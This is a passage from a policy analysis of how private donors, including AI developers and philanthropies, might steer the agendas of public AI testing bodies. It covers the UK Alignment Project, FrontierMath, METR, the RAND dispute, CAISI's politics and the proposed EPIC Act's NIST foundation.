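
This is close to the arrangement that the earlier cases support. A public body chose the subject, advertised it, ranked the applications and pooled the money, so no grantee depends on a single company. Nobody has to worry about a donor's opinion of a particular researcher, the way NIH did with the NFL.

The arrangement also has weaknesses. UK AISI lists expert advisers who "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. One is Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The institute's list describes him as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and does not mention his OpenAI role. Another is Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit, LawZero, won one of the 60 grants. The advisers may have had no part in choosing individual grants, but both men have a conflict of interest in the sense used here.

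The institute also tests models made by some of the companies that pay into its fund, the Alignment Project. The fund's money goes to outside researchers and does not pay for those tests, so if OpenAI stopped contributing, the grantees would lose funding but the testers would not be directly affected. However, the fund does use the institute's time. Each shortlisted applicant worked with a research sponsor for four weeks to improve the proposal. If most of the sponsors were the institute's own scientists, helping 101 applicants will have taken a good deal of time from people who could have been testing models. This is a small example of the staff shortage in the budget model, although the institute had presumably decided that alignment research was worth the time before any company offered to help.

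When it announced the grants, UK AISI said that applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026.

### FrontierMath and the cost of a late disclosure

Most tests of advanced models happen outside government, though the British and American centres also test them. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) therefore overstates the case when it complains that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by developers or by testers the developers pick. Private evaluators have dealt with developers' money for longer than public bodies have, with bad results in one case.

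In November 2024 the nonprofit research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had supported the work.

The details came out over the next month. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Unlike its competitors, it could see most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the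 problems.

Epoch responded by publishing the terms and promising to tell future contributors about funding and access at the start. It also prepared a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. This was an improvement because a model that had memorised answers would do worse on those 50 than on the rest. In April 2025, the public version of o3 scored about 10% in Epoch's own test, which was lower than OpenAI's result from December. The gap doesn't show that anyone cheated, because the public model was different from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably used more computing time, and the two tests used somewhat different sets of problems.

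Most of the criticism was about result bias, specifically whether OpenAI had trained on the answers. The choice of subject attracted less attention. OpenAI paid for a test of advanced mathematics, an ability that developers like to advertise. FrontierMath was valuable, and there was nothing wrong with wanting it. But a group with limited staff spent months recruiting mathematicians that it could have spent on a test no developer was keen to pass.

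A confidentiality clause like the one Epoch accepted would be far more damaging in a public body. Readers couldn't take a conflict of interest into account if they didn't know about it, and staff would have no reputational reason to refuse a gift, since nobody would find out about it.

### Evaluators that refuse company money

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models can carry out long tasks on their own, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and relies mainly on charitable donations. It does accept free model access and computing credits, which let it run a company's models without paying for them.

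The distinction makes sense because credits can't pay salaries, so METR would not have to dismiss staff if a developer withdrew its credits. But credits still affect what METR can test. Suppose a tester has $100,000 to spend and each long task costs $100 to run. The tester can afford 1,000 runs on the models of a company that gives no credits, but can do as many runs as the credits cover on the models of a company that does. It will learn more about the second company's models. For some tests, such as looking for rare bad behaviour, whether the tester finds anything depends on the number of runs.

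Access also gives a developer influence over publication. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI had shared confidential information, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR rightly disclosed this requirement and said it did not apply to its other published reports. METR's rule against taking money did not prevent this condition, which the CDC Foundation forbids its donors to impose.

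The developers also pay for evaluation research together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In October 2023 the Forum and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, meant mainly to support new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, administered the fund with advice from a committee that included people from AI companies. In 2025 Meridian closed and the Forum took over managing the fund.

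Pooling the money meant that no single developer could reward or punish a researcher, but it did not address the interests the developers share. The developers had chosen dangerous capabilities as the subject, and the fund's calls for proposals have covered biological security, cybersecurity and AI agents. These risks are important, and a developer can also look responsible by paying for research on them, which is less true of copyright or job losses. When Meridian closed, the researchers lost the only intermediary between them and the companies whose models they were studying.

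### The dispute over RAND and catastrophic risk

A prominent dispute over whose questions dominate government AI testing began weeks after the testing centre was set up. On 14 December 2023, six Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees wrote to NIST about its plans to give research grants to outside groups. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST officials had told committee staff on 2 November that they intended to fund two groups, apparently without competition. The lawmakers did not name the groups, but two people with knowledge of the matter said one was RAND, a large research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s.

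The lawmakers objected to the lack of competition and to the quality of the science. They wrote that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". Their footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biological attacks that had not gone through academic peer review.

Other critics were more concerned about RAND's donors. In 2023 RAND received more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy is closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing catastrophes. Many researchers told the reporter that people in this movement exaggerate catastrophic risks from AI, which distracts regulators from harms that are already happening.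 Some suspected that the distraction was deliberate, given the movement's ties to leading AI companies.

NIST replied that it was looking into a competitive process and had not made a decision. It's unclear whether the grant to RAND went ahead. The grant would have moved money from NIST to RAND, rather than from a donor to an agency. The donor would have had influence because it had already paid for the staff and expertise that made RAND an obvious partner.

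In a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, later told RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, that RAND apparently had "an outsized role" in drafting Biden's executive order, which set NIST's tasks. A RAND spokesperson had said that RAND only provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Influence on the order could matter more than any grant, because NIST would have carried it out in good faith without needing to know who had suggested its provisions.

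Cruz also complained about staff on loan to the government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny, then a White House official, brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all its funding. Buchanan came under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which a NIST foundation could also use to place fellows. Georgetown kept paying him, but the government reimbursed it every month, so no donor paid for his White House work. He said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff. The newspaper conceded that donors often back people who already agree with them, and that such ties don't prove anyone was taking orders.

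Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 he moved that stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The transfer removed his chance of personal profit, but it may also have given a major funder of AI safety work a financial interest in one developer, so a funder's charitable status does not guarantee its financial independence.

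These sums are large compared with government spending on testing. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year.

| Money | Amount | Compared with CAISSI's yearly $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) | 75% |
| Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to RAND for AI and biosecurity | More than $15 million | More than 150% |
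| Alignment Project, total | £27 million (about $36 million) | 360% |
| UK AISI's yearly budget | About $80 million | 800% |
| Open Philanthropy's grants to the Georgetown centre, 2019 to 2021 | $97 million | 970% |

CAISSI's allocation happens to equal that of the hypothetical agency in the budget model. If that agency wanted to spend a fifth of its money on a topic, a gift of more than $2.5 million earmarked for that topic was enough to change how it divided its spending. Every private sum in the table is well above $2.5 million.

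### Crowding out or filling a gap

People who worry about present harms have a reasonable argument, because governments have few testers, and those who spend a month on a biological weapons test can't use that time to test whether a model discriminates against job applicants. Donors also fund the fellowships and research groups from which governments recruit, so they can influence what the next group of officials thinks is worth testing without interfering with anything. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that the fight was over how to define AI governance, "based on what we decide is the most important thing to measure".

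The donors answer that they fund what others neglect, and that a charity would add less by funding the same topics as everyone else. Open Philanthropy has long said that it chooses causes partly by how little attention they get. When it began funding research on whether AI could help someone start a pandemic, few academics and almost no government offices were studying the question. Companies, governments and ordinary research funders already had reasons to study accuracy or bias, and voters who have been misled can complain, unlike the victims of a future catastrophe.

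The disagreement is partly about how likely the catastrophes are and partly about whether the extra tests took testers away from other work. Nobody has published the staffing records that would settle the second question.

In January 2024, a month after the lawmakers' letter, RAND published an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks with or without the help of a language model. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that worried donors buy alarming results, because the finding did not help anyone who wanted to frighten regulators. But it is weak evidence on whether donors influence which risks get studied, since RAND had still studied biological attacks rather than something else.

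Later events also make it harder to credit the donors with the government's agenda. The Trump administration had no sympathy for effective altruists, yet when it renamed the centre in June 2025, it told staff to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Donors may have helped put these subjects on the agenda in 2023, but the government has kept them there without the donors' help, evidently because national security officials wanted the tests for their own reasons.

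### No documented case so far

No documented case shows a donor changing which tests a public AI evaluation body runs. Scale says the government chose the tests under their agreement. The Alignment Project had already chosen its subject and received applications before OpenAI's gift became public. The RAND dispute concerned a grant that NIST may never have made.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that donors don't change public bodies' agendas, because there have been only three arrangements (Scale, the NIST consortium and the Alignment Project). If one in three such arrangements changed a public body's agenda, and outsiders always found out, there would still be a 30% chance of seeing no case among the three. If outsiders found out only half the time, the chance would be 58%. Discovery can also take years. The alcohol institute's talks with drinks companies stayed hidden for about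 five years, and the Scale agreement is less than two years old. Fenkell would not tell FedScoop about any other work Scale was doing with the centre.

Nor do the two public bodies seem to publish lists of tests they considered and dropped, which would help outsiders to notice a change.

### How the government steers its own testers

Changes to the agenda by the government are much easier to document than changes by donors. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members of its AI consortium a new agreement, in which it dropped earlier references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". No donor had been involved, but members who had joined to study discrimination found that their subject had been removed from the agreement.

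The centre then published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025 and May 2026. In a letter, the Republican senator Ted Budd praised the centre for showing how Chinese models compared with American ones and for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). A government that wants American companies to win has a stake in such comparisons, much as a drug company does in trials against a rival's drug, though the centre's findings may well be correct.

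In June 2026 officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the order. The pause was to last while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI, and the centre would keep testing models internally. Officials were worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

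That executive order moved some of the testing elsewhere. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and it let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought this gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Budd asked the White House to keep the centre involved and to let it publish where possible.

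The public knows little about the new tests. In August, a White House official said the voluntary testing framework was complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for documents about the framework under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. In early November, the national cyber director's office declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

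The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns lost the post within days in April 2026. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in an open dispute with Anthropic at the time. It had earlier declared the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for all lawful purposes. The removal could reflect that dispute, or it could have been a strict precaution against a conflict of interest. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the director of NIST took over as acting head.

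Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the administration would soften findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had also called for the government to give it more money and support, so a developer can want a stronger tester even when a government wants softer findings.

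A report explaining how a model helped testers get past a particular defence would be useful to attackers, so there is good reason to keep some results secret. But the halt on reports covered far more than dangerous details. The government can keep a detailed report classified and still publish a list of the risks it tested for, and that list would be enough to reveal most steering.

The centre still publishes some work. On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much help AI gives people ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI). Scale, a private partner, published the government-backed test DualChem in October, including models' scores. By then the centre had stopped publishing its own reports of how models scored.

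Public money is therefore a poor baseline for judging private gifts. Political appointees had already changed CAISI's agenda, so a donor who moved its work towards some neglected harm might make that agenda better or worse. Donors would also need those appointees' approval. If a charity had offered the centre $2 million in 2025 to test models for discrimination, the officials deciding whether to take it would have worked for an administration that had just removed fairness from the consortium's agreement.

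## Foundation charters and the proposed NIST foundation, tested against the cases

When Congress creates an agency foundation, it can write rules into the charter that restrain both donors and officials. It did this for the three health foundations, and the bill for a NIST foundation borrows some wording from their charters. The health foundations' record therefore gives some idea of how the bill would work.

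### The three charters

The table compares the three foundations' charters, all of which are federal law. The NIH foundation's charter is in the U.S. Code (2022), the CDC Foundation's is in the Code section titled *Establishment and duties of Foundation*, and the FDA foundation's is in the section titled *Establishment and functions of the Foundation*. The details on open records and on how the NIH foundation fills vacancies come from Gallo and colleagues.

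| | NIH foundation | CDC foundation | FDA foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the first board | Four members of Congress and the heads of NIH and the FDA, from a National Academy of Sciences list | A five-person committee, set up by a nonprofit with a federal grant | The heads of four health agencies, from lists by the Academy, patient groups, professional societies and trade bodies |
| Who fills vacancies | The board | The board | The appointed members |
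| Industry seats | No fixed number, but seats for the "general public" may go to affected industries | None reserved and none barred | 4 of 14, and at most 30% if the board grows |
| Agency's vote | None (the heads of NIH and the FDA attend) | None (the CDC's director is a liaison) | None (the heads of the FDA and NIH attend) |
| Yearly report on donors | Source, amount and restrictions | Source, amount and restrictions | Source and use of all funds |
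| Limits on earmarks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Appropriate limits" |
| Audits | Every year | Every two years | No clause |
| Who may inspect the books | The health secretary and the Comptroller General | The health secretary and the Comptroller General | No clause |
| Open-records law | Generally exempt | Generally exempt | Generally exempt |

No agency has a vote on its foundation's board. This makes it harder for an agency to use its foundation to suppress awkward work, but the agency also can't vote down a gift it dislikes and can only refuse to take part. Board members choose their own successors, so after the first few years neither Congress nor the agency has much say over who runs the foundation.

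The FDA foundation's charter is the strictest on who may influence the work. Besides limiting industry seats and earmarks, it requires the foundation to set rules for peer review and to publish its bylaws for public comment. Congress was presumably more careful because the FDA regulates the likely donors. But the charter is the weakest on disclosure, since it has no audit clause and no explicit duty to report the conditions attached to a gift.

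One clause in the NIH charter has donors and the foundation select research fellows together, on the recommendation of staff in the NIH laboratory and with the agreement of NIH's director. A drug company that paid for a fellowship could therefore lawfully help choose who worked in a government laboratory.

Anyone who works at NIH or the CDC with foundation funding must first sign an agreement accepting the agency's ethical standards. For the CDC, that agreement cannot include section 209, the criminal ban on outside pay for government work. Congress thus let donors pay people to work inside the CDC but kept those workers under the agency's other ethics rules.

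Finally, the NIH and CDC charters require each foundation's board to ensure that nothing the foundation does will "compromise, or appear to compromise" the integrity of a government programme. FNIH had that duty when it passed the NFL's complaints to NIH. A rule this broad gives staff very little help in deciding what to do when a large donor calls.

### The 2018 demand for donors' names

In July 2018 the House Appropriations Committee told FNIH and the CDC Foundation to include the source and amount of every gift of money in their annual reports, along with any restrictions on its use. It also told them not to list "anonymous" as the source of a restricted gift. The charters already required everything except the rule on anonymity.

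CrossFit, the fitness company that was fighting the soft drink industry's role in research, had reviewed the foundations' reports and complained to House staff. CrossFit's head of government relations said the disclosures "weren't even close to following the law", according to AJMC. The foundations replied that they had complied and that their reports resembled those of other nonprofits.

The comparison with other nonprofits is a poor defence, because Congress does not require most nonprofits to publish the source and amount of each gift. It is harder to judge whether the reports met the legal standard. The charters set no penalty for leaving out a donor and put no one in charge of checking that the reports are complete. The committee's instruction was also in a report accompanying a spending bill. Organisations usually follow such reports, but they are not law.

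The CDC Foundation's current list of programmes gives the donors and purpose of each programme, so outsiders can tell that most have a single donor.

### The EPIC Act in Congress

Members of both parties backed the EPIC Act when it was first introduced in the House on 7 June 2024. The House Science Committee advanced it six days later, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (2024). Brazille (2024) reported that the committee passed it on a voice vote and that its sponsors saw private money as a supplement to NIST's budget from Congress. More than 40 organisations and prominent figures, including four former NIST directors, endorsed the bill, but it did not advance beyond the committee.

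The bill's sponsors reintroduced it on 1 April 2025, this time in both chambers, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate*. As of May 2026, AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* (2025) listed no action on the House bill after its introduction.

Congress can create an agency foundation as part of a larger bill. The Energy Department's foundation passed in August 2022 as part of the CHIPS and Science Act, a large law on semiconductors and research. Two of the broadest AI bills of 2026 don't list a NIST foundation among their sections, though a broad AI bill would have been a natural place for one. The U.S. House's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), from April, would write the AI testing centre into law and support international standards meetings. The U.S. House's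 *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would also establish the centre and create a system of licensed outside auditors.

The House Science Committee then considered ten AI bills in June 2026, but not the EPIC Act. It approved the AI Security and Innovation Act by 29 votes to 0. A substitute text (House Science Committee, 2026) would establish the testing centre under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

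None of these bills seems to have incorporated the EPIC Act. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What the 2025 text would require

The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* would create a nonprofit called the Foundation for Standards and Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement). A board with eleven voting members would run it. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, would appoint the first eleven, if possible from a list provided by the National Academies. After that, the board would fill its own vacancies.

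The members must come from a broad range of backgrounds, including universities, private companies, standards bodies, investors and charities. Unlike the FDA foundation's charter, the bill sets no limit on industry seats. A 30% cap would allow three of the eleven. Without a cap, AI developers and their investors could in principle hold a majority, although the Secretary would find it hard to justify appointing such a board under the requirement for a broad range of backgrounds.

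NIST's director would attend without a vote, and no Commerce Department employee could be a voting member, so an administration could not use its own employees' votes to stop a project that embarrassed it. But the Secretary's choice of the first eleven members would matter for years, because they would serve four and a half or five years and then help choose their successors.

The bill copies its rule on earmarks from the FDA foundation's charter. The NIST foundation's bylaws must set "appropriate limits" on donors' ability to decide how the foundation uses their money or who receives it. The board would decide what was appropriate, so it could refuse all earmarks, let donors name a subject but not a researcher, or permit nearly anything. The FDA foundation has attracted so little private money that its experience is weak evidence of how the rule would work.

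The foundation would have to publish a yearly report naming everyone who gave it support and describing the support and any restrictions on it. This would rule out anonymous gifts. However, the NIH and CDC charters require their foundations to report the amount of each gift of money, while the bill requires only a "description", so the foundation could argue that "a cash donation for AI testing" is enough.

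The reports would also arrive late. Each one is due by 1 February and covers the previous fiscal year. If the foundation used the federal fiscal year, a gift made on 30 September could become public four months later, but a gift made on 1 October could stay out of the reports for 16 months. AI developers replace their models every few months, so people might act on the results of a donor-funded test and move on to a newer model before they learned who had paid for the test.

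The foundation would be audited every year and would have to open its books to the Secretary of Commerce and the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. The public would have less access, because the bill exempts the foundation from the law that makes federal advisory committees hold open meetings, and open-records law would generally not cover its files since it would not be an agency. Journalists could still request any emails it sent to NIST.

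Within five years, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, would have to report to Congress on whether the foundation was achieving its mission and how it was operating. GAO could use that review to look for donor influence, though the bill does not require it to. To tell whether donors had influenced NIST's choice of tests, GAO would also need to know which tests NIST had considered and dropped, but nobody would have to record them.

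### What the text leaves out

Nothing in the bill would stop the foundation from taking money from a company whose models NIST tests. The specific ban on conflicts of interest bars officers, employees and board members from discussing a matter that would affect their own finances, or those of a relative or an organisation in which they have an interest. An OpenAI employee on the board would presumably have to sit out the discussion of a gift from OpenAI, but the other members could still accept it.

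The bill also has no rules on contact between donors and NIST staff. It requires the foundation to bring together representatives of NIST, universities, companies and nonprofits to develop its activities. Such meetings are useful because companies know things about their models that NIST does not. But the alcohol institute's staff got into trouble partly for working out a study with the companies that would pay for it. The bill would make something similar a part of the foundation's job, without requiring open meetings or minutes.

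Unlike their counterparts at NIH and the CDC, foundation-paid fellows at NIST would not have to sign an ethics agreement with the agency. The foundation's board would set their conflict of interest standards, though NIST could also impose its own as a condition of entry, and probably would.

Bylaws could fill these gaps, but a board can drop a bylaw as easily as it adopts one, and this board would be under pressure to raise money. The argument for relying on bylaws is that they are easier to amend than laws. The CDC Foundation's best protections, such as its rule that donors may not see results before the public does, are in its guidelines and not its charter, and a NIST foundation could copy them on its first day.

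The bill makes that pressure explicit by requiring the board to "actively solicit" gifts and the foundation to give Congress, within a year, a plan to support itself within the following five years. NIST could give the foundation between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year. Congress asked for a similar plan from the Department of Agriculture's foundation, the Foundation for Food and Agriculture Research. Gallo and colleagues report that it replied in 2019 that federal money was a "critical component" of its model, and that partners would be harder to attract without it.

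Suppose the NIST foundation needed $1.25 million a year to run and charged the CDC Foundation's usual 16% fee on top of project money. It would need to raise about $9.1 million in gifts every year to cover its running costs. A board that was short of that target in its fourth year would find it hard to turn down a developer offering $5 million.

### The case for a foundation

The Institute for Progress bases its argument for rapid evaluations on how badly people predict AI progress. In June 2021, expert forecasters expected AI to reach 50% on a set of competition mathematics problems by 2025, but it did so in 11 months. Congress sets budgets a year at a time, so it can't set aside money to test an ability that nobody expects. A foundation could release emergency funds as soon as a new model appeared.

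This is a good argument, but it only supports gifts that the foundation could spend on any test, because a donor can't earmark money for a risk that nobody has thought of yet. An emergency fund would need such gifts, but most of the money that donors give the CDC Foundation is restricted.

The second proposal is prizes for new benchmarks. The Institute for Progress complains that most widely used benchmarks are lists of multiple-choice questions, and wants tests of abilities with real consequences, such as doing scientific research without help. NIST can already offer prizes, but has spent only about 0.1% of its research budget on them since 2011, and the head of the agency must personally approve any competition above $1 million. A foundation could offer larger prizes faster. The agriculture foundation, for example, has a $6 million competition for ways to tell the sex of a chick before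 it hatches.

Prizes also reduce steering because outside teams do most of the work. A prize for chemistry benchmarks would take fewer of NIST's own testers away from other subjects than a chemistry project inside the agency would. But a donor could still choose the subject of the prize.

The Institute for Progress also argues that a foundation would be more accountable than other private fellowship schemes, because Congress would set its mission and receive its reports. This may be the best reason for people who distrust donors to support the bill, since blocking it would leave the existing private schemes in place.

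The Institute for Progress wants three safeguards: clear written rules on how the foundation makes decisions and how donors may be involved, regular reviews of those rules, and staff willing to set boundaries. It thinks FNIH's staff were too hesitant to remind the NFL of its agreement. But it also advises interested donors to tell Congress, NIST and the National Academies what kinds of programmes they "would be excited to fund". This would help the foundation start quickly, but it would also let donors describe their preferences to the people choosing the board before the board had any priorities of its own.

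The Federation of American Scientists goes further and would have the foundation tell donors that their gifts won't lead to a focus on specific projects or give them any authority over how the foundation manages its work. Donors would have to declare their interests in any project they wanted to fund. A board of outside advisers would comment on priorities, and the foundation would hold public forums before starting sensitive programmes such as those on AI safety.

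If the foundation applied the first of these rules strictly, it would have to refuse most earmarked gifts, and so most of the money an agency foundation usually raises. The Federation doesn't estimate how much would remain. It suggests measuring success by the amount raised, the number of partnerships, the fit with NIST's mission and the speed of response, but a foundation could do well on all four while donors chose its subjects.

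Neither group can promise that a foundation would be fast. The Energy Department's foundation got its first board in May 2024, nearly two years after Congress authorised it. FNIH took six years to launch, and another seven to settle on the kind of work it does now.

### Natcast and the need for a law

It would be risky for NIST to help set up a supporting charity without authorisation from Congress, as a 2025 dispute over Natcast shows. Natcast was a nonprofit that the Biden administration had helped create to run a national semiconductor research centre. In August 2025 the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion that that administration had committed to it. The department argued that officials had created Natcast unlawfully, because federal law forbids an agency to set up a corporation to act on its behalf unless Congress has specifically authorised it. Congress had called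 for a semiconductor centre run in partnership with industry, but had not ordered the department to create a corporation.

The EPIC Act would avoid this objection, since it directs the Secretary of Commerce to establish the foundation, but the Act would not protect the foundation from a Secretary who disliked it. NIST's yearly payment would be optional, and NIST could refuse to accept the foundation's money or fellows. Natcast was also vulnerable because it depended on federal funds. A foundation with many private donors could survive a hostile administration more easily, but it would depend on those donors instead.

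### The clauses and the earlier failures

The table applies the 2025 text to what went wrong in the earlier cases. The last two cases did not involve an agency foundation, so the table applies the text as if the money had gone through one.

| What went wrong | Closest clause | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The NFL objected to a researcher | Limits on donors' choice of recipient | None, since the league's agreement already gave it no choice |
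| The NFL withdrew its money | None | None |
| Alcohol institute staff courted drinks companies in secret | Open books | None, since the staff hid the talks from the foundation |
| The drinking trial was likely to miss harms | None | None |
| Coca-Cola had friendly access to CDC officials | Naming of donors | Exposes the gifts but not the emails |
| Roche paid for research on a message that could help sell its drug | Limits on earmarks, naming of restrictions | Prevents it if the board is strict, and otherwise exposes it |
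| OpenAI's support for the FrontierMath benchmark stayed secret | Naming of donors | Exposes it, but up to 16 months late |
| Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI after Scale had signed with the government | None | None |

The bill protects best against secret donors and worst against pressure on people or the choice of a convenient design, which is what happened in the two biggest scandals. The bill also includes a general duty not to "compromise, or appear to compromise" the integrity of an agency, but nearly the same words in FNIH's charter prevented neither scandal.

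The Democratic committee staff who investigated the NFL case wanted FNIH to write clearer rules on donors' communications with NIH, agree with each donor at the start how much influence it would have, and remind donors that NIH policy bars them from grant decisions. They also wanted a joint procedure for dealing with a donor that misbehaved. The EPIC Act includes none of this, although Congress could add it in a few lines.

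FNIH responded to that investigation in a public statement in May 2016, which Gallo and colleagues quote. It denied wrongdoing and said it had strengthened its protocols in a way that "will prevent unauthorized contact among parties". By then the alcohol institute's staff had been in contact with drinks companies for about three years without FNIH's knowledge. A foundation's rules can't control an agency's employees, so a rule on contact would have to bind NIST as well.

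The bill would let the board refuse a gift, as FNIH's board did with the opioid makers' money. But FNIH had many other donors to protect when it refused, and a new foundation with a deadline to become self-supporting would have fewer donors to protect.

### A $5 million gift for chemical-risk tests

Suppose the EPIC Act passes and an AI developer offers the foundation $5 million for tests of whether models help people make chemical weapons. The government's AI testing centre already tests the developer's models, and the developer has an agreement with NIST.

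The foundation could ask for this money even if NIST could not. The Commerce Department's guidelines bar its agencies from soliciting their own contractors, but the foundation would not be part of the department. Its board would decide whether an earmark for chemical tests was within its "appropriate limits". The earmark would probably qualify, since the subject is important, the government already works on it, and the donor has not named a researcher.

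A 16% fee would leave $4.31 million for the tests and $690,000 for the foundation. If the foundation cost $1.25 million a year to run, the fee from this one gift would cover more than half of that. The bill's conflict of interest rule would not apply, because it covers people's finances and not the foundation's.

The foundation could then hire a contractor, transfer the money to NIST or pay fellows to work there. Of these, fellows would do the most to relieve NIST's staff shortage. If each cost $500,000 a year, the money would pay for four of them for about two years. They could test every developer's models honestly and find things the public needs to know, but towards the end of the second year people would start to wonder whether the donor would renew the funding.

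The gift would also be large relative to the testing centre's yearly allocation of $10 million. If the centre wanted to spend a fifth of its money on chemistry, then under the earlier budget model, a gift of more than $2.5 million in one year would change its priorities. The centre could stay below that threshold by spending the $4.31 million evenly over five years, or about $862,000 a year, but it would keep its priorities only if it was free to move some of its own money to other subjects. If it wanted to spend 5% on chemistry, the threshold would be about $526,000, so even the slower schedule would shift its work.

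The bill would let the board attach the following conditions, which are based on the earlier cases, but would not require any of them. The developer would pay in full at the start, so that it could not withdraw as the NFL did. The centre would choose the testers and run the same tests on every company's models. The developer would see the results at the same time as the public, and the foundation would announce the gift immediately instead of waiting for its annual report.

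Even on those terms, the developer would have chosen to put the new money into chemistry rather than, for example, tests of whether chatbots mislead voters. Whether that matters depends on how the centre would have spent $5 million of its own. If it had already published a ranked list with chemistry near the top, the gift would mostly speed up its plans. The bill requires the foundation to describe how it will communicate its research priorities, but not to publish any priorities before it accepts gifts.

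### Other ways to pay for the tests

Donors could put their money into a common pool without earmarks. Suppose the centre has $10 million and wants to spend a fifth of its total budget on chemistry. An unrestricted gift of $2.5 million would raise spending on all other subjects from $8 million to $10 million. The $5 million chemistry gift would add at most the same $2 million to those subjects, and only if the centre could freely move its own money to them. An unrestricted dollar therefore adds at least twice as much to spending on other subjects as a dollar earmarked for chemistry.

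Donors may not be willing to give on those terms. It is encouraging that OpenAI gave the UK's Alignment Project £5.6 million without choosing the projects, but developers already favoured the fund's subject. Pooling donations also does not protect against interests that all the donors share.

Compulsory fees would remove the donor's power to withdraw funding. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA a fee when they ask it to review a drug, and the FDA would not review a drug if the company withheld the fee. But fees can also influence what an agency does. For the first ten years, the FDA could spend these fees only on reviewing applications, not on monitoring drugs for harm once they were on sale. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates with the industry over goals such as how quickly it will finish reviews.

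NIST has no approval to withhold from developers who don't pay, so Congress would have to require them to pay. The June 2026 discussion draft comes close to this. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to retain a licensed auditor. If each developer could choose its own auditor, this would resemble the old system in Gujarat, where plants paid certified auditors who often reported false readings. A fee paid to a central pool would be safer. Ten such developers could raise $5 million a year by paying $500,000 each, which is less than 0.1% of each one's revenue.

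The draft also shows how a law can set the questions in advance. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in certain listed ways. The definition covers help with chemical weapons but not misleading voters.

Ordinary appropriations are the simplest alternative. Five million dollars is at most half a percent of NIST's budget. At the June meeting of the House Science Committee, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed raising the centre's authorised funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Even if it had passed, Congress would have needed a separate law to provide the money. At the same meeting, the committee voted to have the centre assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. This also steered the centre's work, but elected politicians did it in public, and the amendment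 carried its sponsor's name.

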